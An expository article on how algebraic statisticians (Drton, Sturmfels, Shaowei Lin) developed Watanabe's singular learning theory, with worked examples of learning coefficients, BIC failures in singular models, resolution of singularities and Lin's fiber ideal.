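# How algebraic statisticians took up Sumio Watanabe's theory: Drton, Sturmfels and Shaowei Lin

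## What did Watanabe's theory explain, and what did it leave hard to compute?

Algebraic statistics is the study of statistical models using algebraic geometry, commutative algebra and combinatorics. Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, worked out how Bayesian models with redundant parameters behave on large samples. Between 2008 and 2017, a group of algebraic statisticians made the central quantity of his theory easier to compute. The group included Mathias Drton, Bernd Sturmfels of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sturmfels's doctoral student Shaowei Lin.

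That quantity is the learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. It sets the size of the penalty for complexity in Bayesian model selection. In textbook models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in many models with hidden variables it is smaller and hard to compute.

### One coin, two scores

Lin's Berkeley thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011), starts with 100 coin tosses that gave 53 heads and 47 tails. One model of these data is a fair coin, which has no parameters and gives the observed sequence a probability of $(1/2)^{100}$, about $7.89 \times 10^{-31}$. A second model is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $w$.

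One way to score a model is by its maximum likelihood, the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter. For the second model, that parameter is $w = 0.53$ and the score is $9.45 \times 10^{-31}$, which is higher than the fair coin's score. The second model scores at least as well as the fair coin on any data, because the fair coin is its special case $w = 1/2$.

The Bayesian score is the marginal likelihood: the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameters according to a prior distribution. With a uniform prior on $w$ this is

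$$\int_0^1 w^{53}(1-w)^{47}\,dw \approx 1.17 \times 10^{-31},$$

and now the fair coin is ahead by a factor of nearly seven. Most values of $w$ between 0 and 1 fit 53 heads in 100 very badly, and the average includes all of them.

### Where the BIC penalty comes from

For most models the averaging integral has no convenient closed form, so statisticians approximate it for large samples. Write the likelihood of $n$ observations as $e^{-nf(\omega)}$, where $\omega$ stands for the $d$ parameters together and $f$ is minus the average log-likelihood per observation. As $n$ grows, only the neighbourhood of the minimum of $f$ contributes. Suppose that $f$ has a single minimum $\omega^*$ inside the parameter space, and that its matrix of second derivatives there, the Hessian $H$, is invertible. Near $\omega^*$ the function $f$ is then a quadratic bowl, the integrand is a Gaussian bump, and with prior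 density $\varphi$ the integral comes to

$$\int e^{-nf(\omega)}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega \;\approx\; e^{-nf(\omega^*)}\,\varphi(\omega^*)\,\sqrt{\frac{(2\pi)^d}{\det H}}\;n^{-d/2}.$$

This is the Laplace approximation. The bump's width is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ in each of the $d$ directions, which gives the factor $n^{-d/2}$. Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows leaves the maximized log-likelihood minus $(d/2)\log n$. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978. For Lin's coin, the full Laplace formula gives $1.18 \times 10^{-31}$, within one per cent of the exact value. The BIC, which here divides the maximum likelihood by $\sqrt{100}$, gives $0.94 \times 10^{-31}$, which is less accurate but still ranks the two models correctly.

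The formula needs both assumptions about $f$. If $f$ reaches its minimum along a curve, there is no single point to expand around, and if $H$ is not invertible, the formula divides by zero. The expected value of $H$, for data from the model itself, is the Fisher information matrix. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Any other model is singular. The one-coin model is regular, with Fisher information $1/(w(1-w))$ for $w$ strictly between 0 and 1.

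Singular models are common in practice. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) describe all the classical models with hidden variables as singular, including mixtures, factor analysis and hidden Markov models.

### The two-coin model

Lin's third model for the tosses adds a hidden step. Someone first flips a coin with a blue side and a red side, which comes up blue with probability $t$. After blue they toss a fair coin; after red they toss a coin that lands heads with probability $w$. The statistician sees only heads or tails. The probability of heads is

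$$p = \tfrac{t}{2} + (1-t)w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p - \tfrac12 = (1-t)\left(w - \tfrac12\right).$$

If the truth is a fair coin, the model fits perfectly when $w = 1/2$, whatever $t$ is, because both coins are then fair. It also fits perfectly when $t = 1$, whatever $w$ is, because the second coin is never tossed.

The Fisher information confirms the trouble. A single coin with heads probability $p$ has information $1/(p(1-p))$, and by the chain rule the matrix for $(t,w)$ is that number times the product of the gradient $(1/2 - w,\; 1-t)$ with its own transpose. Such a matrix has rank one at most, so it is singular at every parameter. On the line $w = 1/2$ its only non-zero entry is $4(1-t)^2$. (The thesis prints $8(1-t)^2$ there, and 1 for the one-coin model; neither slip affects the argument.)

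To see what happens to the marginal likelihood, replace the random log-likelihood by its expected behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler function $K(\omega)$ is the divergence from the true distribution $q$ to the model's distribution at $\omega$: the expected value, under $q$, of $\log q(x) - \log p(x\mid\omega)$. It is zero exactly where the model matches the truth. For the two-coin model and a fair truth,

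$$K = -\tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 - 4(1-t)^2\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2\right) \approx 2(1-t)^2\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which vanishes on the two lines $w = 1/2$ and $t = 1$. The lines meet at a right angle on the edge of the parameter square.

The integral $Z(n) = \int e^{-nK}\varphi\,d\omega$ depends on how much prior probability lies where $K$ is below roughly $1/n$. In a regular model with two parameters, that region is a small ellipse with area proportional to $1/n$. Here it is a pair of thin strips along the two lines. In the rescaled coordinates $x = 2|w - 1/2|$ and $y = 1-t$, which both run from 0 to 1, $K \approx x^2y^2/2$. The part of the unit square where $xy < \delta$ has area $\delta(1 + \log(1/\delta))$, and setting $\delta$ to about $n^{-1/2}$ gives an area of order $n^{-1/2}\log n$, far more than $1/n$. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, David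 Kewei Lin works through a close relative of this integral by hand and finds that most of it comes from the two long strips, with comparatively little from the corner where they meet.

The general tool for extracting such exponents is the zeta function

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(\omega)^{-z}\,\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

For small $z$ the integral converges. As $z$ increases, $K^{-z}$ blows up faster near the zeros of $K$, until at some value the integral diverges. That value is the smallest pole of $\zeta$. If the pole is at $\lambda$ and has order $\theta$, then $Z(n) \approx C\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{\theta-1}$ for some constant $C$. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $\theta$ its multiplicity; algebraic geometers know $\lambda$ as the real log canonical threshold. For the two coins the calculation takes one line:

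$$\zeta(z) \approx \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac{x^2y^2}{2}\right)^{-z} dx\,dy = 2^z\left(\int_0^1 x^{-2z}dx\right)^{2} = \frac{2^z}{(1-2z)^2}.$$

There is a double pole at $z = 1/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The higher terms of $K$ don't change either value. The BIC with $d = 2$ would use 1 in place of $\lambda$ and have no $\log\log n$ term.

The answer changes if the true distribution is biased. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the matching parameters form a single smooth curve, $(1-t)(w-1/2) = 0.1$, and near the curve $K$ grows quadratically with distance from it. The pole at $1/2$ is then simple, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\theta = 1$. The learning coefficient and its multiplicity therefore depend on both the model and the true distribution, so counting parameters is not enough to find them.

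One might object that observed frequencies are almost never exactly one half, so that the special case hardly matters. Lin's reply uses the constants. For a true heads probability $q > 1/2$, with $q$ held fixed, the leading term is

$$Z(n) \approx \sqrt{2\pi q(1-q)}\;\log\frac{1}{2q-1}\;n^{-1/2},$$

and for a fair coin it is $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;n^{-1/2}\log n$. The first constant grows without limit as $q$ approaches $1/2$. Lin puts $q = 1/2 + 1/n$ into the first formula and recovers the $n^{-1/2}\log n$ of the second, up to a constant factor. At a distance of $1/\sqrt n$, the usual size of sampling error, even the constant agrees. Strictly speaking this stretches a formula derived for fixed $q$, but it is good evidence that the singular point affects ordinary data in its vicinity.

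### Watanabe's expansion

So far $K$ has stood in for the real log-likelihood, which is random. Watanabe proved that the substitution preserves the exponents. For $n$ observations from a true distribution $q$ in the model, the marginal likelihood $L_n$ satisfies

$$\log L_n = \ell_n(q) - \lambda\log n + (\theta-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $\ell_n(q)$ is the log-likelihood of the data under the true distribution, the last term is random but stays bounded in probability, and $\lambda$ and $\theta$ are the ones from the zeta function of $K$. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, already had an expansion of this form, with the bounds $0 < \lambda \le d/2$ and $1 \le \theta \le d$. Lin dates the breakthrough to 2001, the year of the journal article *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, and the full treatment is in Watanabe's book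 of 2009.

As Drton and Plummer summarize it, the theorem requires a compact parameter space (or at least a compact set of parameters matching the truth), distributions with a common support, and log-likelihood ratios that have power series in the parameters and a square-integrable bound. Its first term contains the likelihood of the unknown truth, whereas the BIC's contains the maximum likelihood. For factor analysis and several other models, the difference between the two stays bounded, so one may swap them. For mixtures of normal distributions with unrestricted means, the difference can grow like $\log\log n$, which is as large as the correction term.

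In a regular model with a prior that is positive at the true parameter, $\lambda = d/2$ and $\theta = 1$, which gives the BIC. For a singular model with an everywhere positive prior, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, so the BIC penalty is, if anything, too heavy. This bound depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default, is zero at the singularities, and Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$.

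The effect appears at modest sample sizes. Drton and Plummer took a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, which has three parameters (two means and a weight), and simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100. They computed each marginal likelihood from ten million draws from the prior, divided it by the likelihood of the true distribution, and plotted twice the logarithm of this ratio against $\log n$. The slope should be $-2\lambda$. With data from a genuine two-component mixture, it was $-2.98$, against the $-3$ that the parameter count predicts. With data from a single standard normal, where the second component is redundant, it was $-1.62$. Singular theory predicts $-1.5$, or $\lambda = 3/4$, and the predicted line lies within the simulation's confidence bands. Counting the parameters differently could not give this value, because any count makes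 $\lambda$ half of an integer, which $3/4$ is not.

### Computing λ by resolution of singularities

The two-coin calculation was short because $K$ was, near enough, a single monomial $x^2y^2$, and the integral split into one factor per variable. A general $K$ has no such form. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem of 1964 guarantees that a change of variables can always produce it. For an analytic $K$ there is a map $\omega = \rho(\mu)$ from a $d$-dimensional manifold to the parameter space such that in local coordinates, up to factors that never vanish,

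$$K(\rho(\mu)) = \mu_1^{2\kappa_1}\cdots\mu_d^{2\kappa_d}, \qquad \det\rho'(\mu) = \mu_1^{\tau_1}\cdots\mu_d^{\tau_d},$$

with non-negative integer exponents. Such a map is a resolution of singularities. The second equation keeps track of how $\rho$ distorts volume. In the new coordinates, with a positive prior, the zeta function is a product of integrals $\int_0^1 \mu_i^{\tau_i - 2\kappa_i z}\,d\mu_i = 1/(\tau_i + 1 - 2\kappa_i z)$, each with a pole at $(\tau_i+1)/(2\kappa_i)$. Hence

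$$\lambda = \min_i \frac{\tau_i+1}{2\kappa_i},$$

where the minimum runs over all coordinates in all the local charts, and $\theta$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together in one chart. It follows that $\lambda$ is always a rational number. Many different resolutions exist for the same $K$, and all of them give the same $\lambda$ and $\theta$.

In the regular case $K = x^2 + y^2$, substituting $x = u$, $y = uv$ gives $K = u^2(1+v^2)$ and the area element $u\,du\,dv$. The coordinate $u$ therefore has $2\kappa = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, so $\lambda = (\tau+1)/2\kappa = 2/2 = 1$, which equals $d/2$ as expected. This substitution is a blow-up, the basic step in building a resolution. The function $(y^2 - x^3)^2$, whose zero set has a sharp cusp at the origin, needs three blow-ups to resolve. They introduce coordinates with ratios $2/4$, $3/6$ and $5/12$, and the cusp curve itself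 contributes $1/2$. The smallest of these ratios gives $\lambda = 5/12$.

Resolution also repairs the probability theory. The average log-likelihood ratio $K_n$ equals $K$ plus noise of size $\sqrt{K/n}$, and the natural way to study the noise is to divide it by $\sqrt K$. On the zeros of $K$, where the posterior concentrates, this gives $0/0$. After resolution $\sqrt K$ is the monomial $\mu^\kappa = \mu_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\mu_d^{\kappa_d}$, up to sign, and it divides the log-likelihood ratio of each observation exactly. What remains is

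$$K_n = \mu^{2\kappa} - \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\mu^\kappa\,\xi_n(\mu),$$

where $\xi_n$ converges to a Gaussian process even on the zeros.

### The cost of a resolution

Hironaka's theorem comes with algorithms, so in principle $\lambda$ is computable for any model that meets Watanabe's conditions. The difficulty is that the algorithms must be applied to $K$, which is a sum of terms $q_i\log(q_i/p_i(\omega))$ for discrete data and an integral of logarithms for continuous data. In his December 2011 slides, *Singular Learning Theory*, Lin calls the existing algorithms "intractable" for such non-polynomial functions. Polynomials can also be hard, because the sequence of blow-ups is not unique. According to *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023), its length and complexity depend heavily on the choices made at each step, in ways that mathematicians still understand poorly.

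Before Lin's thesis, researchers computed learning coefficients one model at a time, by directly analysing functions derived from $K$. Aoyagi, Watanabe and Yamazaki did this for certain mixtures and for reduced-rank regression, and Rusakov and Geiger did it for naive Bayes networks with binary variables. The two-coin model is easier because its $K$ depends on the parameters only through the polynomial $(1-t)(w-1/2)$, and the exponents can be read from that polynomial without any logarithm. Lin's fiber ideal, an algebraic object built from the model's parametrizing functions, extends this shortcut to a large class of models.

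## What does the 2009 book teach about Bayesian integrals?

In May 2008, three years before finishing his thesis, Lin attended a week-long seminar on algebraic statistics at the Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach in Germany's Black Forest. The institute advertised the seminar to doctoral students and postdocs, with room for 23, in *Oberwolfach Seminars 2008* (2008). Zhiqiang Xu and Piotr Zwiernik also attended. Drton, Sturmfels and Seth Sullivant gave thirteen lectures between 12 and 16 May, and published an expanded version as a book, *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics* (2009).

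The last lecture chapter, "Bayesian Integrals", has two sections. Section 5.1 covers large samples and introduces Watanabe's theory, citing his then-forthcoming book for the proofs. Section 5.2 shows how to compute marginal likelihoods exactly when the sample is small.

### Choosing a model with a penalty

Section 5.1 starts with information criteria, which score a model by its maximized log-likelihood minus a penalty for complexity. The BIC is one, and another is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), whose penalty is the model's dimension.

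Theorem 5.1.3 gives conditions under which the right model gets the best score. The competing models are subsets of a regular exponential family, such as the multivariate normal distributions or, for data with finitely many outcomes, all distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. Suppose that model A contains the true distribution. If model B does not come arbitrarily close to that distribution, A gets the better score with probability tending to 1, as long as the difference between the penalties grows more slowly than $n$. If B also contains the true distribution, A gets the better score with probability tending to 1 as long as B's penalty exceeds A's by an amount that grows without limit.

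A false model's maximized log-likelihood is lower than a true model's by an amount proportional to $n$, so a difference in penalties that grows more slowly than $n$ cannot make up for it. The maximized log-likelihoods of two true models differ only by a bounded amount, so the smaller model eventually wins if the larger one's extra penalty grows without bound. The AIC's extra penalty is constant, so the AIC can keep choosing a needlessly large model however much data there is. The BIC's extra penalty grows like $\log n$, so the BIC eventually rejects both false models and needlessly large ones.

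The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the two subsets. Haughton published it in 1988 for smooth models, and Drton and colleagues point out that the proof never uses smoothness. So within an exponential family, the BIC selects the smallest true model given enough data, even if the candidates are singular.

The BIC's link to Bayesian statistics needs stronger assumptions. By Theorem 5.1.5, the Laplace approximation, also due to Haughton, the log marginal likelihood equals the BIC score up to a bounded error. The theorem requires a smooth, one-to-one parametrization that has a continuous inverse and a matrix of first derivatives with full rank at the true parameter. The prior must be smooth, and positive near that parameter.

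### The cuspidal cubic

The approximation can fail even in a model with a single parameter $c$. Suppose the data are $n$ points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution with identity covariance matrix and mean $g(c) = (c^2, c^3)$. As $c$ varies, the mean traces a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. The map $g$ is one-to-one, but its derivative $(2c, 3c^2)$ vanishes at $c = 0$. Theorem 5.1.5 therefore applies everywhere on the curve except at the cusp.

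Let $(\bar X_1, \bar X_2)$ be the sample mean and $\varphi$ the prior density. Apart from a factor that does not involve $c$, the marginal likelihood is

$$I_n = \int \exp\left\{-\tfrac n2\left[(c^2-\bar X_1)^2 + (c^3-\bar X_2)^2\right]\right\}\varphi(c)\,dc .$$

Suppose the true parameter is $c = 0$. Then $\bar X_1 = Z_1/\sqrt n$ and $\bar X_2 = Z_2/\sqrt n$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Now substitute $c = n^{-1/4}c'$. This turns $\sqrt n\,c^2$ into $c'^2$ and $\sqrt n\,c^3$ into $n^{-1/4}c'^3$, while $dc$ contributes a factor $n^{-1/4}$:

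$$I_n = n^{-1/4}\int \exp\left\{-\tfrac12\left[(c'^2-Z_1)^2 + (n^{-1/4}c'^3-Z_2)^2\right]\right\}\varphi(n^{-1/4}c')\,dc' .$$

As $n$ grows, the cubic term disappears and the prior density tends to $\varphi(0)$. The integral converges in distribution to

$$\varphi(0)\int \exp\left\{-\tfrac12\left[(c'^2-Z_1)^2+Z_2^2\right]\right\}dc',$$

which is random but does not depend on $n$. Hence $\log I_n = -\tfrac14\log n + O_p(1)$. (The book prints the power on the second bracket as 3 instead of 2, both before and after the substitution. Its formula for the limit has the correct square.)

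The penalty at the cusp is therefore $\tfrac14\log n$, half of the BIC's $\tfrac12\log n$. Near $c = 0$ the mean's distance from the origin grows only as $c^2$, so every parameter within about $n^{-1/4}$ of zero is compatible with the data. At an ordinary point of the curve, the compatible parameters lie within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the truth. In Watanabe's terms, $K = (c^4+c^6)/2$ and $\lambda = 1/4$.

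The cusp also affects its neighbours, much as the singular point of the two-coin model did. For a true parameter $c_0 \neq 0$, replacing the sample mean by its expectation and applying the Laplace formula gives

$$\varphi(c_0)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n}}\;\frac{1}{|c_0|\sqrt{4+9c_0^2}},$$

which grows without limit as $c_0$ approaches zero. It reaches the order $n^{-1/4}$ when $c_0$ is about $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations that is 0.1, so the $\tfrac12\log n$ penalty can mislead at parameters visibly different from zero.

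### From a random integral to a fixed one

Setting $Z_1 = Z_2 = 0$ in the cusp calculation changes the limiting constant but leaves the factor $n^{-1/4}$ alone. In other words, one can replace the data by their expected value and still get the right penalty. Theorem 5.1.7 extends this to other models. It has four assumptions:

- the model lies in a regular exponential family;
- a polynomial map from an open subset of $\mathbb R^d$ parametrizes it;
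- the set of parameters that match the true distribution is compact;
- the prior density is smooth, and positive on that set.

Under these assumptions, Watanabe's expansion still holds when the maximized log-likelihood replaces the log-likelihood of the unknown true distribution, because the two differ by a bounded amount in a regular exponential family. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\theta$, which the book calls $q$ and $s$, come from the deterministic integral $\int e^{-nK(\omega)}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$.

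Removing the randomness is the useful step for an algebraist, because the log-likelihood changes with every sample, while $K$ depends only on the model and the true distribution. The resulting integral is a Laplace integral, and singularity theory already had methods for these. Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko had collected the methods in a 1988 book, to which Drton and colleagues refer readers for precise results.

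The compactness assumption excludes some simple cases. In the two-coin model, when the data come from a fair coin, the parameters that match the true distribution form straight lines, and the part of a line inside an open set is never compact. Watanabe's more general theorems, which allow a closed and bounded parameter space, cover that model.

### Exact values for small samples

All these formulas leave a bounded error, which may be large compared with $\log n$ when $n$ is 40 or 100. Section 5.2 avoids this error by computing the integral exactly. The section is an early draft of Lin, Sturmfels and Xu (2009), *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models*. Their method applies to discrete data and to mixtures of two independence models, with uniform priors or the more general Dirichlet priors.

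In an independence model, the likelihood is a single monomial in the parameters. If $x_0,\dots,x_t$ are probabilities that sum to 1, with a uniform prior, then

$$\int x_0^{b_0}\cdots x_t^{b_t}\,dx = \frac{t!\;b_0!\cdots b_t!}{(b_0+\cdots+b_t+t)!}.$$

For 53 heads and 47 tails this gives $53!\,47!/101!$, the $1.17\times10^{-31}$ of Lin's one-coin model.

The leading example for mixtures is a table of 40 pairs of DNA letters. It has four rows and four columns, for A, C, G and T, with 4 in each diagonal cell and 2 everywhere else. A hidden coin, with probability $\pi$, selects one of two sets of row and column probabilities, so that

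$$p_{ij} = \pi\,\alpha_i\beta_j + (1-\pi)\,\gamma_i\delta_j .$$

The model has 13 free parameters, but the distributions they produce form a set of dimension 11. Different parameters therefore give the same distribution, and the Hessian in the Laplace formula is not invertible. Finding the maximum of this likelihood was a known puzzle, the "100 Swiss Francs problem", until Gao, Jiang and Zhu solved it in 2008.

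The likelihood is the product of the $p_{ij}$, each raised to the count $U_{ij}$ in its cell. Multiplying it out gives a sum of monomials, and each monomial integrates to a ratio of factorials. The marginal likelihood is therefore a rational number, but computing it is laborious because the sum has so many terms. Each term comes from choosing, for every cell, how many of its observations came from the first set of probabilities, which gives $3^{12}\cdot5^4 = 332{,}150{,}625$ choices. Many of them give the same monomial, because the exponents record only the row and column totals of the chosen observations. Lin and colleagues found only 3,892,097 distinct monomials, fewer by a factor of 85.

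We can count the monomials geometrically. Each cell contributes a line segment of possible exponents, from zero to $U_{ij}$ times the exponent vector of that cell's monomial. Adding one point from each segment, in all possible combinations, gives a polytope called a zonotope, and the monomials correspond to lattice points inside it. For two-way tables, a formula by Richard Stanley gives their exact number, so we can tell how long the sum will be before computing it.

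For the DNA table the integral is a fraction with a 43-digit numerator and a 94-digit denominator, about $9.5\times10^{-52}$. For the plain independence model it is $(3!\,(10!)^4/43!)^2$, or about $3.0\times10^{-52}$. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two, is therefore about 3.2 in favour of the mixture. The BIC instead favours independence by a factor of more than a thousand, even if the mixture is assumed to fit the table perfectly, because the mixture has dimension 11 and the independence model has dimension 6. This penalty is much too large here, since the mixture is singular at every independent distribution and the table is close to independent. The small preference for the mixture is still poor evidence of a hidden coin. The average of two random distributions tends to be more even than either of them, so the mixture's prior already favours even tables like this one.

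### Testing the approximations

Exact values also let us measure the error of an approximation. The poster *Exact Evaluation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, by Lin, Sturmfels and Xu, gives the hypothetical example of a gambler who plays 242 games of four coin tosses each. The games with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads number 51, 18, 73, 25 and 75. The marginal likelihood is $5.8\times10^{-57}$ for a single coin and $7.8\times10^{-23}$ for a mixture of two coins, so it is overwhelmingly more plausible that the gambler sometimes swapped the coin between games.

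For the two-coin mixture, the Laplace approximation gives $4.0\times10^{-23}$ and the BIC $3.7\times10^{-23}$, both about half the true value. Swapping the names of the two coins leaves the likelihood unchanged, so it has two equally high peaks. Most of the Laplace error comes from including only one of them. Doubling the Laplace value gives $8.0\times10^{-23}$, which is only 3 per cent too high. The classical theory works well here once both peaks are included, because these data are far from the singularity.

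The same model can be used to test the theory at its singularity. Lin and colleagues took data in exactly the proportions expected from a single fair coin, $1:4:6:4:1$, and increased the number of games in steps of 16. With such data, the marginal likelihood is the fixed integral of Theorem 5.1.7, up to a known factor. Dividing the fall in the logarithm of this integral by the rise in $\log n$ therefore estimates $\lambda$. Their figures give 0.70 between 16 and 32 games and 0.73 between 112 and 128. Watanabe's theory predicts $3/4$, while the BIC's parameter count gives $3/2$, so even these small samples clearly distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues suggest that the method could be developed into a numerical technique for finding $\lambda$.

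The poster also compares two models for six binary variables. A hidden variable influences three of them in the smaller model and four in the larger. The larger model has the worse BIC score, but resolution of singularities predicts that it has the higher marginal likelihood in large samples. For 36 observations generated from the true distribution assumed in that prediction, the exact marginal likelihoods were $0.55\times10^{-17}$ for the larger model and $0.45\times10^{-17}$ for the smaller. This agrees with the prediction, though a ratio of 1.2 at a single sample size is weak support.

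Computing time limits the method. The gambler's 242 games took 45 seconds, but the DNA table took 15 hours and a table of 132 hospital patients took 16 days. Running time depends less on the sample size than on the number of independent totals that the monomials record, which is two for the games and seven for the DNA table. Sample size still matters, though, and Lin and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games could take more than 13 days.

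Random sampling can go further, but it gives an approximate answer. In *Bayesian Integrals on Toric Varieties* (2022), Borinsky, Sattelberger and colleagues apply it to the same kind of coin model. At each point, they replace every polynomial in the integrand with its largest monomial, ignoring coefficients. This gives a simpler integral that they can compute exactly. They then draw random parameters from the simplified density and use them to correct the result.

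### Finding λ by algebra

For large samples one needs $\lambda$ itself, and Section 5.1 works it out for reduced-rank regression. This is a regression model whose $a\times b$ matrix of coefficients has low rank. Take rank one, with the matrix written as $uv^T$ for vectors $u$ and $v$ of lengths $a \ge b$. If the true matrix is not zero, the model is smooth around it and $\lambda = (a+b-1)/2$. If the true matrix is zero, $K$ behaves like

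$$(u_1^2+\cdots+u_a^2)(v_1^2+\cdots+v_b^2),$$

which vanishes whenever $u = 0$ or $v = 0$.

Two blow-ups resolve this function. Put $u_1 = s$ and $u_j = s\,u_j'$ for the other coordinates of $u$, and likewise $v_1 = t$ and $v_j = t\,v_j'$. Then $K$ becomes $s^2t^2$ times a factor that never vanishes, and the volume element acquires a factor $s^{a-1}t^{b-1}$. The zeta function reduces to

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 s^{a-1-2z}\,t^{b-1-2z}\,ds\,dt = \frac{1}{(a-2z)(b-2z)} .$$

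Its smallest pole is $\lambda = b/2$, with $\theta = 2$ if $a = b$ and $\theta = 1$ otherwise. When $a = b = 1$, these are the values for the two-coin model. When $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the coefficient is 3 at a non-zero matrix and 1 at the zero matrix.

Few models are this easy to analyze. Drton and colleagues considered the general resolution program in Singular, a computer algebra system, but found its running time and output size prohibitive. For functions that meet certain conditions, they recommend a shortcut that uses the Newton diagram. To construct it, one plots the exponents of the function's monomials as points, attaches to each point everything above it and to its right, and takes the convex hull. For $x^6+y^4$, the plotted points are $(6,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the diagonal from the origin enters the diagram at $(12/5, 12/5)$. The reciprocal, $5/12$, is the exponent of the Laplace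 integral, and a direct calculation confirms it as $1/6+1/4$. The codimension of the face where the diagonal enters gives $\theta$. For reduced-rank regression with $a = b = 2$ and a zero matrix, the diagonal enters at $(1,1,1,1)$ on a two-dimensional face of a four-dimensional diagram, so $\lambda = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, as the blow-ups also show.

The function $(x-y)^2$ shows why the shortcut needs conditions. Its Newton diagram gives an exponent of 1, but the true exponent is $1/2$ because the function depends only on $x-y$. The monomials $x^2$, $-2xy$ and $y^2$ cancel along the line $x = y$, and the diagram misses this because it is built from the exponents alone. According to Drton and colleagues, many statistical models fail the conditions for this reason or similar ones, and extending Newton diagram methods is an important topic for future work. Lin took up this topic in his thesis.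 None of the twelve groups of open problems in the book's final chapter concerns marginal likelihoods.

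## How did Lin turn the problem into one about polynomials?

In September 2008, four months after the Oberwolfach seminar, Lin talked with Watanabe about the learning coefficients of discrete models, and Watanabe suggested approximating the Kullback-Leibler function $K$ by a sum of squares. In the thesis, Lin credits this conversation as the origin of the fiber ideal. In October 2010 Drton asked whether Gaussian models could have fiber ideals too, and Lin defined a wider class in response, the regularly parametrized models.

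### The fiber ideal

A regularly parametrized model is a regular model whose parameters $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are analytic functions of new parameters $\omega$. In most examples, the map $u(\omega)$ is polynomial. The regular model has no redundancy in its original parameters, so all the redundancy comes from this map.

For a discrete model, the base is the set of all distributions on the $k$ outcomes, and $u$ lists the outcome probabilities. For a Gaussian model, the base is the set of all multivariate normal distributions with an invertible covariance matrix, and $u$ lists the means and covariances.

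Suppose the true distribution has base parameters $\hat u$. The parameters $\omega$ that match the truth are the solutions of $u(\omega) = \hat u$, and together they form the fiber over $\hat u$. The fiber ideal is

$$I = \langle\, u_i(\omega)-\hat u_i \;:\; 1\le i\le k \,\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the set of all sums $h_1(u_1-\hat u_1)+\cdots+h_k(u_k-\hat u_k)$ in which the coefficients $h_i$ are analytic functions of $\omega$. Different lists of functions can generate the same ideal. In the two-coin model with a fair truth, heads contributes $(1-t)(w-\tfrac12)$ and tails contributes the same polynomial with a minus sign, so either one generates the ideal. Multiplying or dividing a generator by a function that never vanishes also leaves the ideal unchanged. This helps with graphical models whose probabilities are polynomials divided by a normalizing factor, because multiplying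 by that factor clears the denominator.

A small Gaussian example is factor analysis with three observed variables and one hidden factor. Each observed variable is $a_i$ times a hidden standard normal variable plus independent noise of variance $\psi_i$. The covariances are then $a_ia_j$ and the variances are $a_i^2+\psi_i$. If the three variables are in truth independent with variance 1, the fiber ideal is

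$$\langle a_1a_2,\; a_1a_3,\; a_2a_3,\; a_1^2+\psi_1-1,\; a_2^2+\psi_2-1,\; a_3^2+\psi_3-1\rangle .$$

For comparison, $K$ is $\tfrac12(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-1}-3+\log\det\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the model's covariance matrix. This formula contains an inverse matrix and a logarithm, while the ideal contains only quadratic polynomials.

### Why the ideal determines λ

An ideal with generators $f_1,\dots,f_r$ has a real log canonical threshold (RLCT) of its own. It is the smallest pole of

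$$\int_\Omega \left(f_1(\omega)^2+\cdots+f_r(\omega)^2\right)^{-z/2}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

and the order of the pole is its multiplicity. Theorem 1.11 of the thesis relates this pair to the learning coefficient:

$$(2\lambda,\theta) = \min_{\omega\in\mathcal V}\; \mathrm{RLCT}_{\Omega_\omega}(I;\varphi).$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the fiber, and $\Omega_\omega$ is a small neighbourhood of $\omega$ in the parameter space $\Omega$. A pair with a smaller threshold counts as smaller. If two thresholds are equal, the pair with the larger multiplicity counts as smaller, because a higher multiplicity makes the marginal likelihood larger.

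The proof starts in the base model. There $K$ is zero only at $\hat u$, and its matrix of second derivatives at $\hat u$ is the Fisher information, which is positive definite because the base is regular. Near $\hat u$, therefore, $K$ lies between two positive multiples of a sum of squares:

$$c_1\sum_i (u_i-\hat u_i)^2 \;\le\; K \;\le\; c_2\sum_i (u_i-\hat u_i)^2 .$$

Substituting $u = u(\omega)$ turns the terms in the sums into squares of the generators of $I$.

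Two functions that bound each other in this way have the same threshold. If $cf \le g$ for some $c>0$, then $e^{-ng} \le e^{-cnf}$, so the integral for $g$ at sample size $n$ is at most the integral for $f$ at sample size $cn$. Multiplying the sample size by a constant does not change the powers of $n$ and $\log n$, so the threshold of $f$ is at most that of $g$. The reverse bound gives the opposite inequality, so the thresholds are equal.

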